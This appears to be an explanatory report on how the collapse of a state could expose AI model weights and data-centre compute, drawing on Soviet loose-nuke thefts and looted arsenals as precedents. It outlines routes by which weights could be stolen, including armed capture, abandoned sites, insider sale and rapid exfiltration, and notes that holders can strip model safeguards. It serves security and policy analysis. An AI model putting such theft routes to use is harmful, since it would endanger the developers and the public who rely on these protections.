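# Collapse of state control and the proliferation of AI weights and compute

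## What is protected, and how a collapse could expose it

A state collapses when its government can no longer police its territory, pay its staff or enforce its law. War, civil war and severe pandemics can all push a state towards collapse. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the danger of "loose nukes", meaning nuclear weapons or weapons material outside reliable custody, became famous. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar concern. Companies protect AI systems of military and economic value with guards, passwords and employees who depend on a functioning country. If the country stopped functioning, the systems might end up with criminal groups, militias or opportunistic states, meaning governments that use another state's collapse to take, buy or shelter its assets and staff. No public record of such a loss has turned up, so any estimate of its likelihood rests on indirect evidence.

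### Weights and compute

An AI model such as a chatbot consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them over months of computation on enormous quantities of text, until the model produces useful output. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, singles out the weights because they embody all the developer's spending on data, research and computing. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and enough hardware to run the model. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

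Compute means the chips, servers, networks and power used to train or run AI models. Its central component is the accelerator, a chip specialized for AI work. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes far more compute than running it afterwards, which is called inference. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the think tank IAPS, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich describe clusters of hundreds of thousands of accelerators in specialized data centers. They expect companies to build many of these outside the West, because energy and permits are scarce at home, and they consider those sites especially vulnerable to attack. A developer's servers could therefore be in a collapsing state even if its home country is stable.

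Weights are stored in the same kind of building. RAND points out that paying customers expect a model to be online at all hours, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. Every site that serves the model needs a copy of the weights that its accelerators can access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes confining the weights to a small number of physical locations.

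Storing the weights in fewer locations would reduce the number of places where a collapse could expose them, though each location would still hold the complete file. This concern applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps secret. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies.

A thief can steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the original file in place, so the owner may not notice. The thief can then make more copies at almost no cost, and nobody can be sure of recovering them all. An accelerator, by contrast, can be in only one place, and whoever takes it has to house, power and cool it.

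The size of the file gives some protection. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich note that frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes them impossible to memorize and hard to move covertly. But a thief only needs to be covert if somebody is watching the network or the building. A line that carries one gigabit per second moves a terabyte in a little over two hours, and a portable drive can hold that much. Encryption may still stop the thief, because it leaves the file unreadable without a secret number called the encryption key.

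### What security borrows from a working state

Walls, locks and cameras mostly delay an intruder until police arrive. If the police never come, a company's own guards are seldom equipped to hold off a militia. Courts help deter theft because an engineer who sells a file risks prosecution, as does the buyer. Guards and administrators stay at their posts because they are paid, which requires banks that can move money. These dependencies follow from how any guarded site works, but studies of AI security rarely state them explicitly.

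Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* puts the power draw of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 295 megawatts. A single rack of accelerators consumes between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. A long power failure would disable cameras and electronic locks once their batteries ran down. It would also stop the accelerators, making the exposed site less useful to intruders.

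A loss of telecoms could also both hinder and help someone who seized a computing site. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for spreading AI inference over many computers, warns that physically local hardware may still depend on remote authentication, software updates, payment systems and whoever holds the encryption keys. A militia that seized such a site might therefore be unable to start the machines. But the owner, cut off from the site, might also be unable to see what the militia was doing or erase the disks from abroad.

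Plans for stronger security depend even more on the state. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) concluded that some measures for protecting the know-how behind AI models, at the two highest of their five security levels, might be out of reach without government help. Those levels include personnel vetting to government standards. A site designed this way would be harder to steal from in ordinary times, but part of its protection would come from the state, which a collapse would remove.

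### Three ways custody fails

Custody is the physical and legal possession of an asset, together with the people and records that keep track of it. Custody can fail through capture, abandonment or sale, and each kind of failure exposes something different.

Capture by force means that an armed group or another state's army takes the site. The captor immediately gets any hardware that survived the fighting, but whether it can read the weights may depend on which employees are still in the building. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a milder form of the pressure those employees could face, in which officials in an adversarial country demand confidential research ideas from a visiting researcher before letting the researcher leave. Gunmen holding a data center could press its administrators for passwords with far less restraint.

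A site can be abandoned without being attacked, if staff stop coming because they are ill, unpaid or afraid and leave the machines behind. Guarding and record-keeping then stop, so a later owner may be unable to tell what is missing or whether anyone made a copy. The staff also take their know-how with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that developers can centralize weights on secured servers, whereas techniques and design knowledge are spread across code, documents, conversations and memory. A government that wanted only the know-how could offer the engineers jobs instead of entering the building.

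Insiders can sell the weights while the site is still running. An insider is a person with authorized access who steals, sells or lets others in. Some insiders can already read the weights or obtain the key, which makes sale the most direct route to a usable copy. Insiders might also release the weights without a buyer, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry about employees who would do so because they believe technology should be free. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. Their rating concerned know-how, which can leak in a conversation, so it applies only partly to weights, which fill a file of several terabytes.

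### Five conditions for a dangerous outcome

A failure of custody is only the start. For a collapse to put a dangerous model to use in the wrong hands, five things must all be true:

1. Custody of the weights or hardware lapses.
2. Someone obtains a readable copy of the weights, or hardware that works.
3. That person or group can run what they have obtained.
4. It gives them more than public models already do.
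5. They use it to do harm or to gain power.

The third condition, hardware that can run the model, is easy to overlook because copying a file takes so little effort. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of countries that depend on foreign AI, advises them to keep lawfully obtained weights in case they lose access to closed models, and calls possession "necessary but not sufficient". These countries would also need hardware powerful enough to serve a model of that size. A militia would need the same hardware, but would have no treasury or national grid to support it.

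Progress in open-weight models affects the fourth. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI, cites near-frontier performance as one reason American firms adopt Chinese open-weight models. A gang that can download a nearly equivalent model has less reason to raid a data center. The remaining gap could still matter if it involved a dangerous skill, or if the stolen model were much newer than any public one.

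For the fifth, Hendrycks and colleagues mainly have in mind the use of models to engineer biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse such requests.

The probabilities of the five conditions multiply. Write P(2 | 1) for the probability that condition 2 holds given that condition 1 already does. Then, for one asset and one possible taker, once a collapse has begun:

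P(dangerous outcome) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so strong evidence against any one condition keeps the product low. No one has measured these factors, and made-up values would make the answer look more precise than it is. Treating the factors as independent would also make the product too small when meeting one condition makes the others more likely. For example, an engineer who sells a decrypted file satisfies the first two conditions at once, and a foreign intelligence service that buys it probably has the hardware to run it.

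The formula also covers only one path. A large collapse could expose several sites to several takers, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is at least as high as that of the likeliest attempt. The extreme case is publication. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because no one can reverse the release and terrorists could then use the model too.

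### Who has raised the worry

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the fullest argument for keeping weights and chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It considers security that could withstand a superpower implausible, and proposes defending instead against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders. It also draws the Soviet comparison, arguing that unsecured enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia were a global threat until the American Nunn–Lugar program helped contain them. It says Washington should similarly urge China to safeguard its AI chips. However, that passage concerns chips, and it addresses a Chinese government in firm control of its territory.

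At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Alexandra Alper of Reuters reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to model weights, and for details of the companies' defenses. He wrote that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity. In describing the letters, Alper mentions no scenario in which the American state itself fails.

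Other work has the same limit. In a letter published in April (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), senators ask AI companies how many Chinese nationals have privileged access to weights and whether the companies would notify the US government of a theft. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) includes a scenario in which a nation-state steals the weights of a powerful model, and examines how well the federal government could detect and respond to such threats. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The first of its ten most important priorities is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, and none of the ten concerns a loss of state control.

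A limited search of the web and of research preprints found no analysis of what would happen to model weights in a state collapse, though it may have missed one. Even the simpler question of how likely adversaries are to steal frontier weights is unsettled, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it among its open research questions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, but both came from companies in stable countries.

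The existing evidence covers different steps in this process. Historical cases, such as the thefts of Soviet nuclear material, can show how guards, staff and buyers behaved when a state failed, though the stolen goods, unlike model weights, could not be copied. Observations of data centers during wars and the COVID-19 pandemic can show whether staff stayed and the power stayed on, but mostly in places where a government still functioned. Engineering assessments can establish which protections would work without staff or a network connection, if the company installed them properly. Calculations of chips, memory and electricity can rule out some captors, but cannot show whether the others would try.

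## The Soviet collapse: which nuclear weapons and materials escaped control

The Soviet Union is the only nuclear-armed state that has broken apart, which makes it the closest precedent for guards and record-keepers losing the government they worked for. The armed forces held its finished warheads, while laboratories, fuel plants and naval stores held much of the uranium and plutonium used to make them. No warhead is known to have been stolen since 1991, but thieves took several kilograms of uranium, and some may still be missing.

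### The arsenal and the early warnings

The number of nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had in 1991 is still uncertain. Norris, in *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago*, counted about 27,000 in service in January 1992 and thought the total could be 30,000 or more with those awaiting dismantling. Of those in service, about 12,000 were strategic weapons, mostly warheads for long-range missiles and bombers. The other 15,000 were tactical weapons, which are smaller, have a shorter range and are mainly for battlefield use. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who worked on the problem as an assistant secretary of defense, puts the total at 35,000, including at least 22,000 tactical weapons, in *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?* (2012). The two estimates differ by thousands, so an outsider could not have detected the loss of a few dozen weapons by comparing totals.

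By Norris's count, 77 percent of the weapons were in Russia at the start of 1992. Ukraine had about 4,000, Kazakhstan 1,400 and Belarus 825. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) made public a CIA list from September 1991 that placed 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia. Tactical weapons had once been more scattered. De Andreis and Calogero, in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (1995), believe that the Soviet military had kept them in all 15 republics.

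At Harvard, Carter, Miller and colleagues (1991) accepted in *Soviet Nuclear Fission* that Soviet engineers had planned for insanity, terrorism and perhaps a minor mutiny, but did not believe that anyone had built in safeguards against revolution, secession and widespread civil chaos. They therefore expected the control system to operate "outside its range of design parameters", where a description of its normal workings would be a poor guide (quoted in De Andreis and Calogero). Blair (1992) worried that while thousands of small warheads were being moved, "renegades" might capture, steal or buy some of them to sell abroad.

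Dick Cheney, then the American defense secretary, discussed the risk in a television interview in December 1991. He said that if the Soviets had 25,000 nuclear weapons and did an excellent job, keeping control of 99 percent of them, as many as 250 could still be loose. The 250 was an illustration based on that assumed 99 percent, although the National Security Archive describes it as a prediction. Cheney also said he had to expect the breakup to spread nuclear weapons.

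Others were less alarmed. In September 1991, the CIA considered the controls generally adequate unless a major crisis such as a country-wide civil war broke out. *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, an article in the American foreign-policy magazine *The National Interest*, suggested that Soviet leaders might be using the danger to get money, since Mikhail Gorbachev and his advisers warned of nuclear chaos while asking the West for billions of dollars.

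By the mid-1990s, concern had widened from warheads to the material inside them. Cote, Allison and colleagues (1996) warned in *Avoiding Nuclear Anarchy* that hundreds of tons of poorly guarded uranium and plutonium could soon leak onto a black market. In an April newspaper article, *Russia's Loose Nukes a Serious Threat to US*, Allison (1996) wrote that Americans were "living on borrowed time" and might suffer nuclear terrorism within a year or two. No such attack followed, but that does not settle whether he had exaggerated the danger, because he had also called for urgent action and the US government did act.

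### Why the warheads stayed in custody

The Soviet military began pulling warheads back before the state fell. According to De Andreis and Calogero, the last ones left Eastern Europe in August 1991. Tactical weapons had probably left Armenia and Azerbaijan earlier because of the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. In December the newly independent republics agreed that all tactical weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would go to Russia by July 1, 1992. Ukraine stopped its shipments in March, resumed them in April under pressure from Washington, and completed them in early May.

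Because of this head start, few tactical weapons were left in the new states when they became independent. In January 1992 Norris counted about 3,000 outside Russia, all of them in Ukraine and Belarus. Allison says 14,000 came back from the other republics in all, which fits his larger estimate of the arsenal better than Norris's smaller one.

Warheads also had their own guards. Norris describes the arrangements partly from Soviet accounts and partly by analogy with American practice. Tactical weapons were kept in bunkers away from their launchers, and the soldiers at the bunkers belonged to a different organization from those who would fire the weapons. Anyone who wanted to ready one for launch needed accomplices in both organizations. Each weapon reportedly sat on a sensor that would sound an alarm and alert the central command if somebody moved it improperly. Trucks carrying warheads reportedly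 ran only after the driver entered a secret code, and many people took part in every stage of a move so that somebody would notice anything odd.

Most weapons probably had electronic locks as well, which open only with a code from higher command. Some also had sensors that arm the warhead only after they detect the acceleration and weightlessness of a real flight. These devices would make a stolen warhead very hard to set off, though they would not prevent the theft itself. Norris did not think detonation was impossible for a thief who had enough time.

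A warhead is also easy to count. An officer of the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the defense ministry in charge of nuclear weapons, said in December 1991 that every warhead and its main components carried serial numbers, so inspectors could follow each one from the factory to its dismantling. A check of serial numbers would therefore show that a warhead had been stolen, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. But this is an official claim, and De Andreis and Calogero note that the true number of warheads remained secret.

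Strategic warheads took longer to leave because governments disagreed over who should command the missile troops. Ukraine's president made military officers on Ukrainian soil swear allegiance to Ukraine alone, while Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the missiles. The governments settled the dispute through negotiation. According to Allison, Russia had all the strategic warheads back by the end of 1996.

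Concentrating the weapons in Russia did not make them entirely safe. In 1994 they were still spread over more than 100 sites, compared with about a dozen for the American arsenal. When war broke out in Chechnya that December, the Russian army ran its operations from Mozdok, a town that also had a base for nuclear bombers.

### Why the uranium was easier to steal

Nuclear weapons use plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). HEU is at least 20 percent uranium-235, an isotope of uranium, and the HEU in weapons is usually about 90 percent uranium-235. The Soviet Union had made well over 500 metric tons of HEU, according to an official whom Norris cites, and an estimated 120 tons of plutonium for weapons. Much of this material was in neither warheads nor army bunkers.

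In November 1994 the American embassy in Moscow reported concerns about "holes in the fence" at Russian nuclear sites. The embassy explained that the Soviet Union had protected its material mainly by controlling people. The secret police restricted everyone's movements, and the state kept nuclear specialists isolated. The sites lacked protective measures that were standard at American ones, so once the police state weakened, an employee who wanted to steal faced few physical obstacles. Stealing uranium was easier than taking potatoes, according to a military investigator, cited by Allison, who looked into a naval officer's theft in 1993.

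The employees were also going unpaid. In July 1993 the minister of atomic energy told President Boris Yeltsin that staff at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the two laboratories that designed Soviet warheads, had not received that month's salaries. Two years later the chairman of a parliamentary subcommittee wrote that nuclear specialists were desperate and that their collapsing incomes endangered the safety of the arsenal. The thefts support these accounts, although officials asking for money have a reason to exaggerate.

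Weak accounting made it hard to tell whether any material was missing. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002), a study of the newly independent states, describes a loss that a senior official of Gosatomnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator, disclosed in 2001. The amount of material a plant received did not match the shipping document. Someone might have stolen the difference in transit, stolen it at the sending plant and forged the document, or made a bookkeeping error.

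### The recorded thefts

Potter and Sokova listed 18 incidents between 1992 and 2001 that they considered significant for the spread of nuclear weapons. They focused on cases that several independent sources confirmed or that a government had reported to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. They also included a few doubtful cases. The table shows every case on their list that involved more than 300 grams of HEU or plutonium.

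| Case | Material | What happened, according to Potter and Sokova |
|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, 1992 | 1.5 kg HEU, 90 percent | An employee took it over five months; police caught the smuggler at the railway station during an unrelated investigation |
| Andreyeva Guba, July 1993 | 1.8 kg HEU, 36 percent | Thieves took fuel rods from a naval store; security forces caught them the same day |
| Sevmorput, November 1993 | 4.5 kg HEU, 20 percent | Thieves took it from a naval shipyard; a suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a customer, and the co-worker told the authorities |
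| St. Petersburg, 1994 | 3.05 kg HEU, 90 percent | Russia reported three arrests; no other source confirms the case |
| Munich, August 1994 | 363 g plutonium | Undercover German police posed as customers |
| Prague, December 1994 | 2.7 kg HEU, 87.7 percent | An anonymous tip led police to a parked car |
| Moscow, June 1995 | 1.7 kg HEU, 21 percent | Security agents arrested three sellers in a sting; one worked at the plant that had held the uranium |
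| Sukhumi, 1992–1997 | About 2 kg HEU, 90 percent | Inspectors found it missing; nobody has recovered it |
| Chelyabinsk region, 1998 | 18.5 kg HEU, enrichment unknown | The security service reported that it had foiled a theft by a group of workers |
| Batumi, April 2000 | 920 g HEU, 30 percent | Georgian police arrested four suspects |
| Elektrostal, May 2000 | 3.7 kg HEU, 21 percent | Police detained a resident who was trying to sell it; only the regulator reported the case |

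Sokova, Potter and Chuen (2007) estimate that skilled builders could make a bomb with as little as 25 kilograms of HEU enriched to nearly 90 percent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tbilisi* (1998) gives about 35 pounds, or 16 kilograms, for a crude device, and says a technically advanced state might conceivably produce a small nuclear explosion with four kilograms. The uranium on the list enriched above 85 percent totals a little over nine kilograms, including the doubtful St. Petersburg case but excluding Chelyabinsk. A terrorist group that had bought every lot would still have fallen short of both the 16- and 25-kilogram estimates.

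The thieves of the early 1990s were mostly amateurs. Potter and Sokova found that in most of the ten cases between 1992 and 1995, an employee acted alone because of severe economic hardship. The thieves then looked for a buyer themselves or went to middlemen who were no better at finding one. Potter and Sokova write that in most cases the buyers were undercover police or intelligence officers, but their table only partly supports this, since it describes a sting in three of the ten cases. In several others, the police acted on a tip or found the material by chance, and the table mentions no buyer.

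The Chelyabinsk case would matter most if it happened as reported, because it involved a group of insiders and nearly enough material for a bomb. The regional head of the Federal Security Service announced it at a press conference in December 1998, two days before the Russian secret services' annual holiday. Some Russian researchers suspect that his office invented the plot to impress its headquarters in Moscow. Potter and Sokova found no later reports of an investigation, a trial or a conviction. But an atomic energy ministry official confirmed the incident in 1999, and some US government analysts still took it seriously in 2002. Even according to the official account, the uranium never left the site.

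Potter and Sokova also saw signs that the trade was changing after 1998. Smugglers seemed to be heading south towards Turkey and the Middle East, where they might find real buyers, instead of west to Germany, where detectives were catching them. Criminal gangs also became involved, though they didn't always have the material they claimed to be selling. In December 2001 police near Moscow arrested six gang members who were offering more than a kilogram of supposedly weapons-grade uranium, which was actually reactor fuel enriched to 2.4 percent and useless for a bomb.

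### Sukhumi, behind a front line

Most of these thefts took place in Russia, which was poor and disorderly but still had police and prosecutors. Neither Georgia nor Russia controlled Sukhumi, the capital of Abkhazia, a region on the Black Sea that broke away from Georgia in a war in 1992 and 1993. The town's Vekua Institute of Physics and Technology began as a laboratory where German scientists worked on Stalin's atomic bomb.

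When Georgian forces fought their way back into the town, the institute's staff patrolled to protect the equipment from looters, scientists there told The Moscow Times (*In Stalin's Bomb Laboratory, Dreams of Preservation*). After the war, 200 scientists fled to Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, and re-established the institute there, according to Dvali's *Instability in Georgia*. Others kept the original institute running in Sukhumi, cut off from most of the world.

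A 1992 inventory listed about two kilograms of HEU enriched to 90 percent. The conflict kept anyone from checking it until 1997, when inspectors from the Russian atomic energy ministry gained access and could not find the uranium. An IAEA mission in May 2001 found no HEU either.

Accounts differ on what happened to the material. William Potter first reported the loss in 1998, after interviews with Georgian and Russian officials and IAEA experts. In 2001 Valter Kashiya, a senior official of the institute, said that the loss involved only 655 grams, which had been recovered in Poland. A year later he said that 655 grams was the amount in his own laboratory before the war, and that the whole institute might have had two kilograms or more. He also warned that terrorists or Iraq might have bought the material. Neither Poland nor Georgia has acknowledged recovering such material, and Georgia never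 reported the loss to the IAEA.

Abkhaz officials deny that anything went missing. Bellona (2005), an environmental organization, relayed a Russian news agency's report that IAEA experts had visited again that year and found all the materials intact. The Moscow Times also reports that a United Nations inspection found all the nuclear material in order. Bellona also mentions a claim that nine kilograms of plutonium might be missing, which the Abkhaz authorities rejected. Dvali reports that Georgian and Russian scientists traced HEU seized in Belarus in 1996 to Sukhumi, but this finding rests only on their opinion.

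Everyone who has spoken about the case has had an interest in it. Abkhaz leaders wanted recognition and a clean record, while Georgians had reason to portray the separatists as dangerous. The two inspections are stronger evidence than any of the interviews. An inspection in 2005 could confirm that the radioactive materials then in storage were safe, but not that HEU had never been there. Most likely, some HEU, perhaps two kilograms, left the institute at some point after the 1992 inventory, and nobody has established where it went.

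Sukhumi is the only case on Potter and Sokova's list in which a government had entirely lost the territory, and the only one in which stolen or missing material was not recovered. A single disputed case cannot establish a rule, but it suggests that the recoveries elsewhere owed much to police who were still working.

### What the Nunn–Lugar program paid for

In late 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar attached an amendment to the defense budget that allowed the Pentagon to spend $400 million securing and destroying Soviet nuclear weapons. President Bush signed it that December. The program grew to about $1 billion a year, and Allison puts the total for it and related programs at $20 billion over two decades. He lists more than 2,370 strategic missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines as destroyed. The money also helped remove strategic warheads from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Under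 a related purchase program, American power plants burned uranium from the equivalent of 20,000 warheads.

Destroying missiles and submarines reduces the threat of war with Russia but does not directly stop a laboratory worker from stealing uranium. Work on preventing such thefts went slowly. Allison writes that legal restrictions and bureaucratic obstacles hampered it between 1992 and 1994, when most of the known thefts occurred. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 1998 that most protective measures at the main Russian nuclear cities were still to come, although $465 million had been spent the previous year on locking up, moving and dismantling weapons and material. Allison estimates that the job was only half done around the end of 2004, leaving enough material for 44,000 weapons vulnerable to theft.

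The surest way to protect material in a weak state was to fly it out. In 1994, under Project Sapphire, the United States removed 600 kilograms of HEU from the Ulba Metallurgy Plant in Kazakhstan. That is enough for 24 bombs at 25 kilograms each, and far more than the total in Potter and Sokova's table. In April 1998, a secret American and British operation called Auburn Endeavor flew about four kilograms of HEU out of the Institute of Physics in Tbilisi, where the US Department of Energy had already improved security in 1996.

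Two institutes in Georgia, one in Tbilisi and one in Sukhumi, each held a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Foreign governments could reach the Tbilisi institute because they could work with the Georgian government. No one who controlled the Sukhumi site had both the authority and the means to let a foreign team remove the uranium, and inspectors arrived years too late. Outside help of this kind requires a host that can consent to it and keep the airport open.

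### Why no stolen bomb has appeared

Allison gives much of the credit to cooperation between Washington and Moscow, and writes in a later retrospective that the two governments prevented a plausible, even likely, catastrophe. He helped design the American policy, so he is partly judging his own work. The dates also weaken any claim that American money kept the tactical warheads safe. Ukraine shipped its last tactical weapons in May 1992, five months after Bush signed the Nunn–Lugar law, and did not sign its first agreements under that law until October 1993. American diplomacy clearly mattered in those months, since Ukraine resumed its shipments under pressure from the secretary of state. The case for crediting aid is stronger for the strategic warheads. De Andreis and Calogero observe that Washington made more progress with Ukraine once it stopped making disarmament a precondition for money.

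Soviet institutions may deserve more of the credit. Ash Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, took that view early. In *Reducing the Nuclear Dangers from the Former Soviet Union*, he called the control system's performance impressive through a coup, a countercoup and the collapse of the central authority. De Andreis and Calogero think it possible that, for a day or two during the August 1991 coup, a single general had all three of the briefcases needed to authorize a launch. But that was a danger of misuse at the top, and the guards at the bunkers seem to have stayed at their posts throughout.

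Thieves took uranium repeatedly but, as far as anyone knows, never took a warhead, although both were in the same bankrupt country, near the same smugglers and possible customers. This supports Carter, because one would expect similar losses of each if hardship or the lack of a market alone determined what was stolen. The most obvious difference is that the warheads had separate guards, alarms and inventories. The comparison is imperfect because an employee can take uranium home a little at a time, as the Podolsk thief did, which is impossible with a warhead.

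The institutions also did not face the worst case. The CIA had made its favorable judgment conditional on there being no country-wide civil war, and none came. Russia inherited the Soviet general staff, the launch codes and the nuclear guards almost whole. The soldiers at a bunker in 1992 served under new flags and for shrinking pay, but they still had officers, orders and a country that claimed the weapons. Carter and colleagues had most feared that the system would have to operate while the society around it disintegrated, and that happened only in part.

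Another explanation is that there were hardly any real buyers. This fits both the failure of sellers in the early 1990s and the difficulty of using a warhead. Ukraine's defense minister told Allison that his country, even with its missile factories and engineers, lacked the technical capacity to operate the weapons on its soil safely. A gang would have been even less able to do so. Allison, however, believes that many hostile states and terrorists would have been eager to buy stolen tactical weapons, and some states did buy former Soviet arms, as the later sale of Soviet-era cruise missiles shows. The demand for fissile material is harder to judge. Potter and Sokova found many press reports of al-Qaeda's efforts to procure nuclear weapons after September 2001, but little concrete or corroborated information in them.

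Luck clearly helped the police. They caught the Podolsk smuggler while investigating something else, and German officers found plutonium in a suspect's apartment in Tengen during another unrelated investigation. The Sevmorput case broke because one man asked the wrong colleague for help. If the authorities found so many thieves by accident, they probably missed others.

### What the records may have missed

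Somebody may also have sold nuclear material, or even a weapon, without anyone noticing. Potter and Sokova think there have probably been many more trafficking incidents than the confirmed ones, which they call a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Skilled insiders who already had a buyer would leave much less for the police to find than a lone technician looking for customers. In the late 1990s, pessimists argued that a competent market might exist behind the clumsy one everyone could see. By 2002, Potter and Sokova thought a few newer cases gave this view some support, although they had seen no clear evidence of a developed black market in weapons material.

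Official figures do not settle how much material was stolen. Russian statements ranged from a denial that any weapons-usable material had been stolen to a count of 52 cases of nuclear theft. For 1993 to 2001, the IAEA's confirmed incidents added up to 8.73 kilograms of stolen and recovered HEU and plutonium, while a Stanford University database gave more than 40. Much of that gap comes from different rules for what to count. For example, Potter and Sokova's total of 42 kilograms includes 18.5 kilograms of uranium from Chelyabinsk, over two-fifths of the total, that never left the facility.

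Reports can also overstate what escaped. Newspapers reported 1.7 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in Batumi in July 2001 and a kilogram in Istanbul that November. Both turned out to be low-enriched uranium, of no use in a weapon, but the corrections got little attention. Some Russian analysts also suspect that officials made up or altered the St. Petersburg seizure of 1994 so that Russia would have something to report to the IAEA.

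More recent statistics cover radioactive material of many kinds, so they are less informative about nuclear weapons. Between 1993 and 2025 the IAEA recorded 4,626 incidents with nuclear or other radioactive material outside regulatory control, of which 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency could not determine the intent in 24 percent of the incidents. Most are unrelated to the Soviet collapse, because the database includes lost medical and industrial sources and contaminated scrap worldwide. Only three of the 147 reports the IAEA received in 2024 probably involved trafficking or malicious use (IAEA, 2025).

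Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database since 1993, over half of them from authorized shipments. Blair was therefore right to single out the time when warheads were in transit. Thousands of warheads crossed the former Soviet Union by truck, train and aircraft without a known loss, which is some of the best evidence that they were well escorted, though it relies on the Russian army's own count.

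Stolen uranium was still surfacing in Georgia more than a decade after the Soviet collapse. In 2003 border guards caught an Armenian man with 170 grams of highly enriched uranium, which he had obtained in Vladikavkaz, a Russian city just north of the Caucasus. Georgian authorities later said it came from Novosibirsk, where a plant makes nuclear fuel. In February 2006 undercover Georgian agents arrested Oleg Khintsagov, a Russian from Vladikavkaz, with 100 grams of uranium enriched to more than 89 percent. He had brought it as a sample and was offering to sell two to three kilograms.

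Nobody established where Khintsagov's uranium came from or when it had left storage. It might have been stolen recently, or stolen in the 1990s and kept for years until a buyer appeared, which is what a Russian official believed had happened to the uranium that police found in Elektrostal in 2000. Georgia complained that Russia had not helped enough with the investigation, and Russians saw the publicity as a political maneuver. About two kilograms of uranium supposedly remained hidden in Vladikavkaz. A year after the arrest, Sokova and colleagues could not tell whether any government had tried to find it.

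## Looted arsenals and laboratories in Albania, Iraq, Libya and Sudan

Most Soviet nuclear guards stayed at their posts. In Albania in 1997, Iraq in 2003, Libya in 2011 and Sudan in 2023, the people responsible for many important sites fled, joined the looting or lost control of the sites to gunmen. These collapses are therefore better evidence than the Soviet one of what people take when nobody stops them. Looters took weapons in Albania, Iraq and Libya. In Iraq, hundreds of tonnes of high explosive also went missing, and looters broke into a uranium store. In Sudan, fighters took over a laboratory that held cholera and polio samples.

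### How the sites lost their guards

Albania had a few weeks of warning before crowds looted its arsenals. The crisis began when several pyramid schemes, which pay early investors with later investors' money, failed and wiped out about $1.5 billion of private savings. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Albania (May 1997)* (1997) reports that the crisis escalated quickly in February 1997 and that mass protests turned into looting of army and police depots. The army's depots were full of weapons that a crowd could use. StrategyPage's *Balkans* (2000) explains that the former communist government had stocked them so that it could arm the population against an invasion.

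In Iraq the invading army had months to prepare. *Radiological Sources in Iraq* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that in late 2002 American planners discussed how to collect radioactive sources, but the Pentagon issued no instructions until July 2003, four months after the invasion. The weapons depots were no better protected. The war plan assumed that regular Iraqi units would "capitulate and provide internal security", and senior officers expected those units to guard the depots. The GAO's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2007) found no fallback plan in case the assumption proved wrong. The units did not provide that security, and on May 23, 2003, the occupation authority formally dissolved the Iraqi army.

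Iraqi troops fled Tuwaitha, the country's largest nuclear site, just before the war. American troops did not secure it until April 7, so it was unguarded for about two weeks, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. nuclear agency inspection team takes first look at Iraq's main plant*. An American defense official told the GAO that no number of soldiers could have controlled the looting in Iraq, though he worked for the agency whose preparations the auditors criticized.

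During Libya's uprising, from February to October 2011, other governments had time to worry about the country's arsenals but had no authority over them. UN investigators later found that armed groups controlled most of the arsenals because of political division and worsening security, according to the Washington Examiner's *UN experts say Libyan arms are fueling conflicts*.

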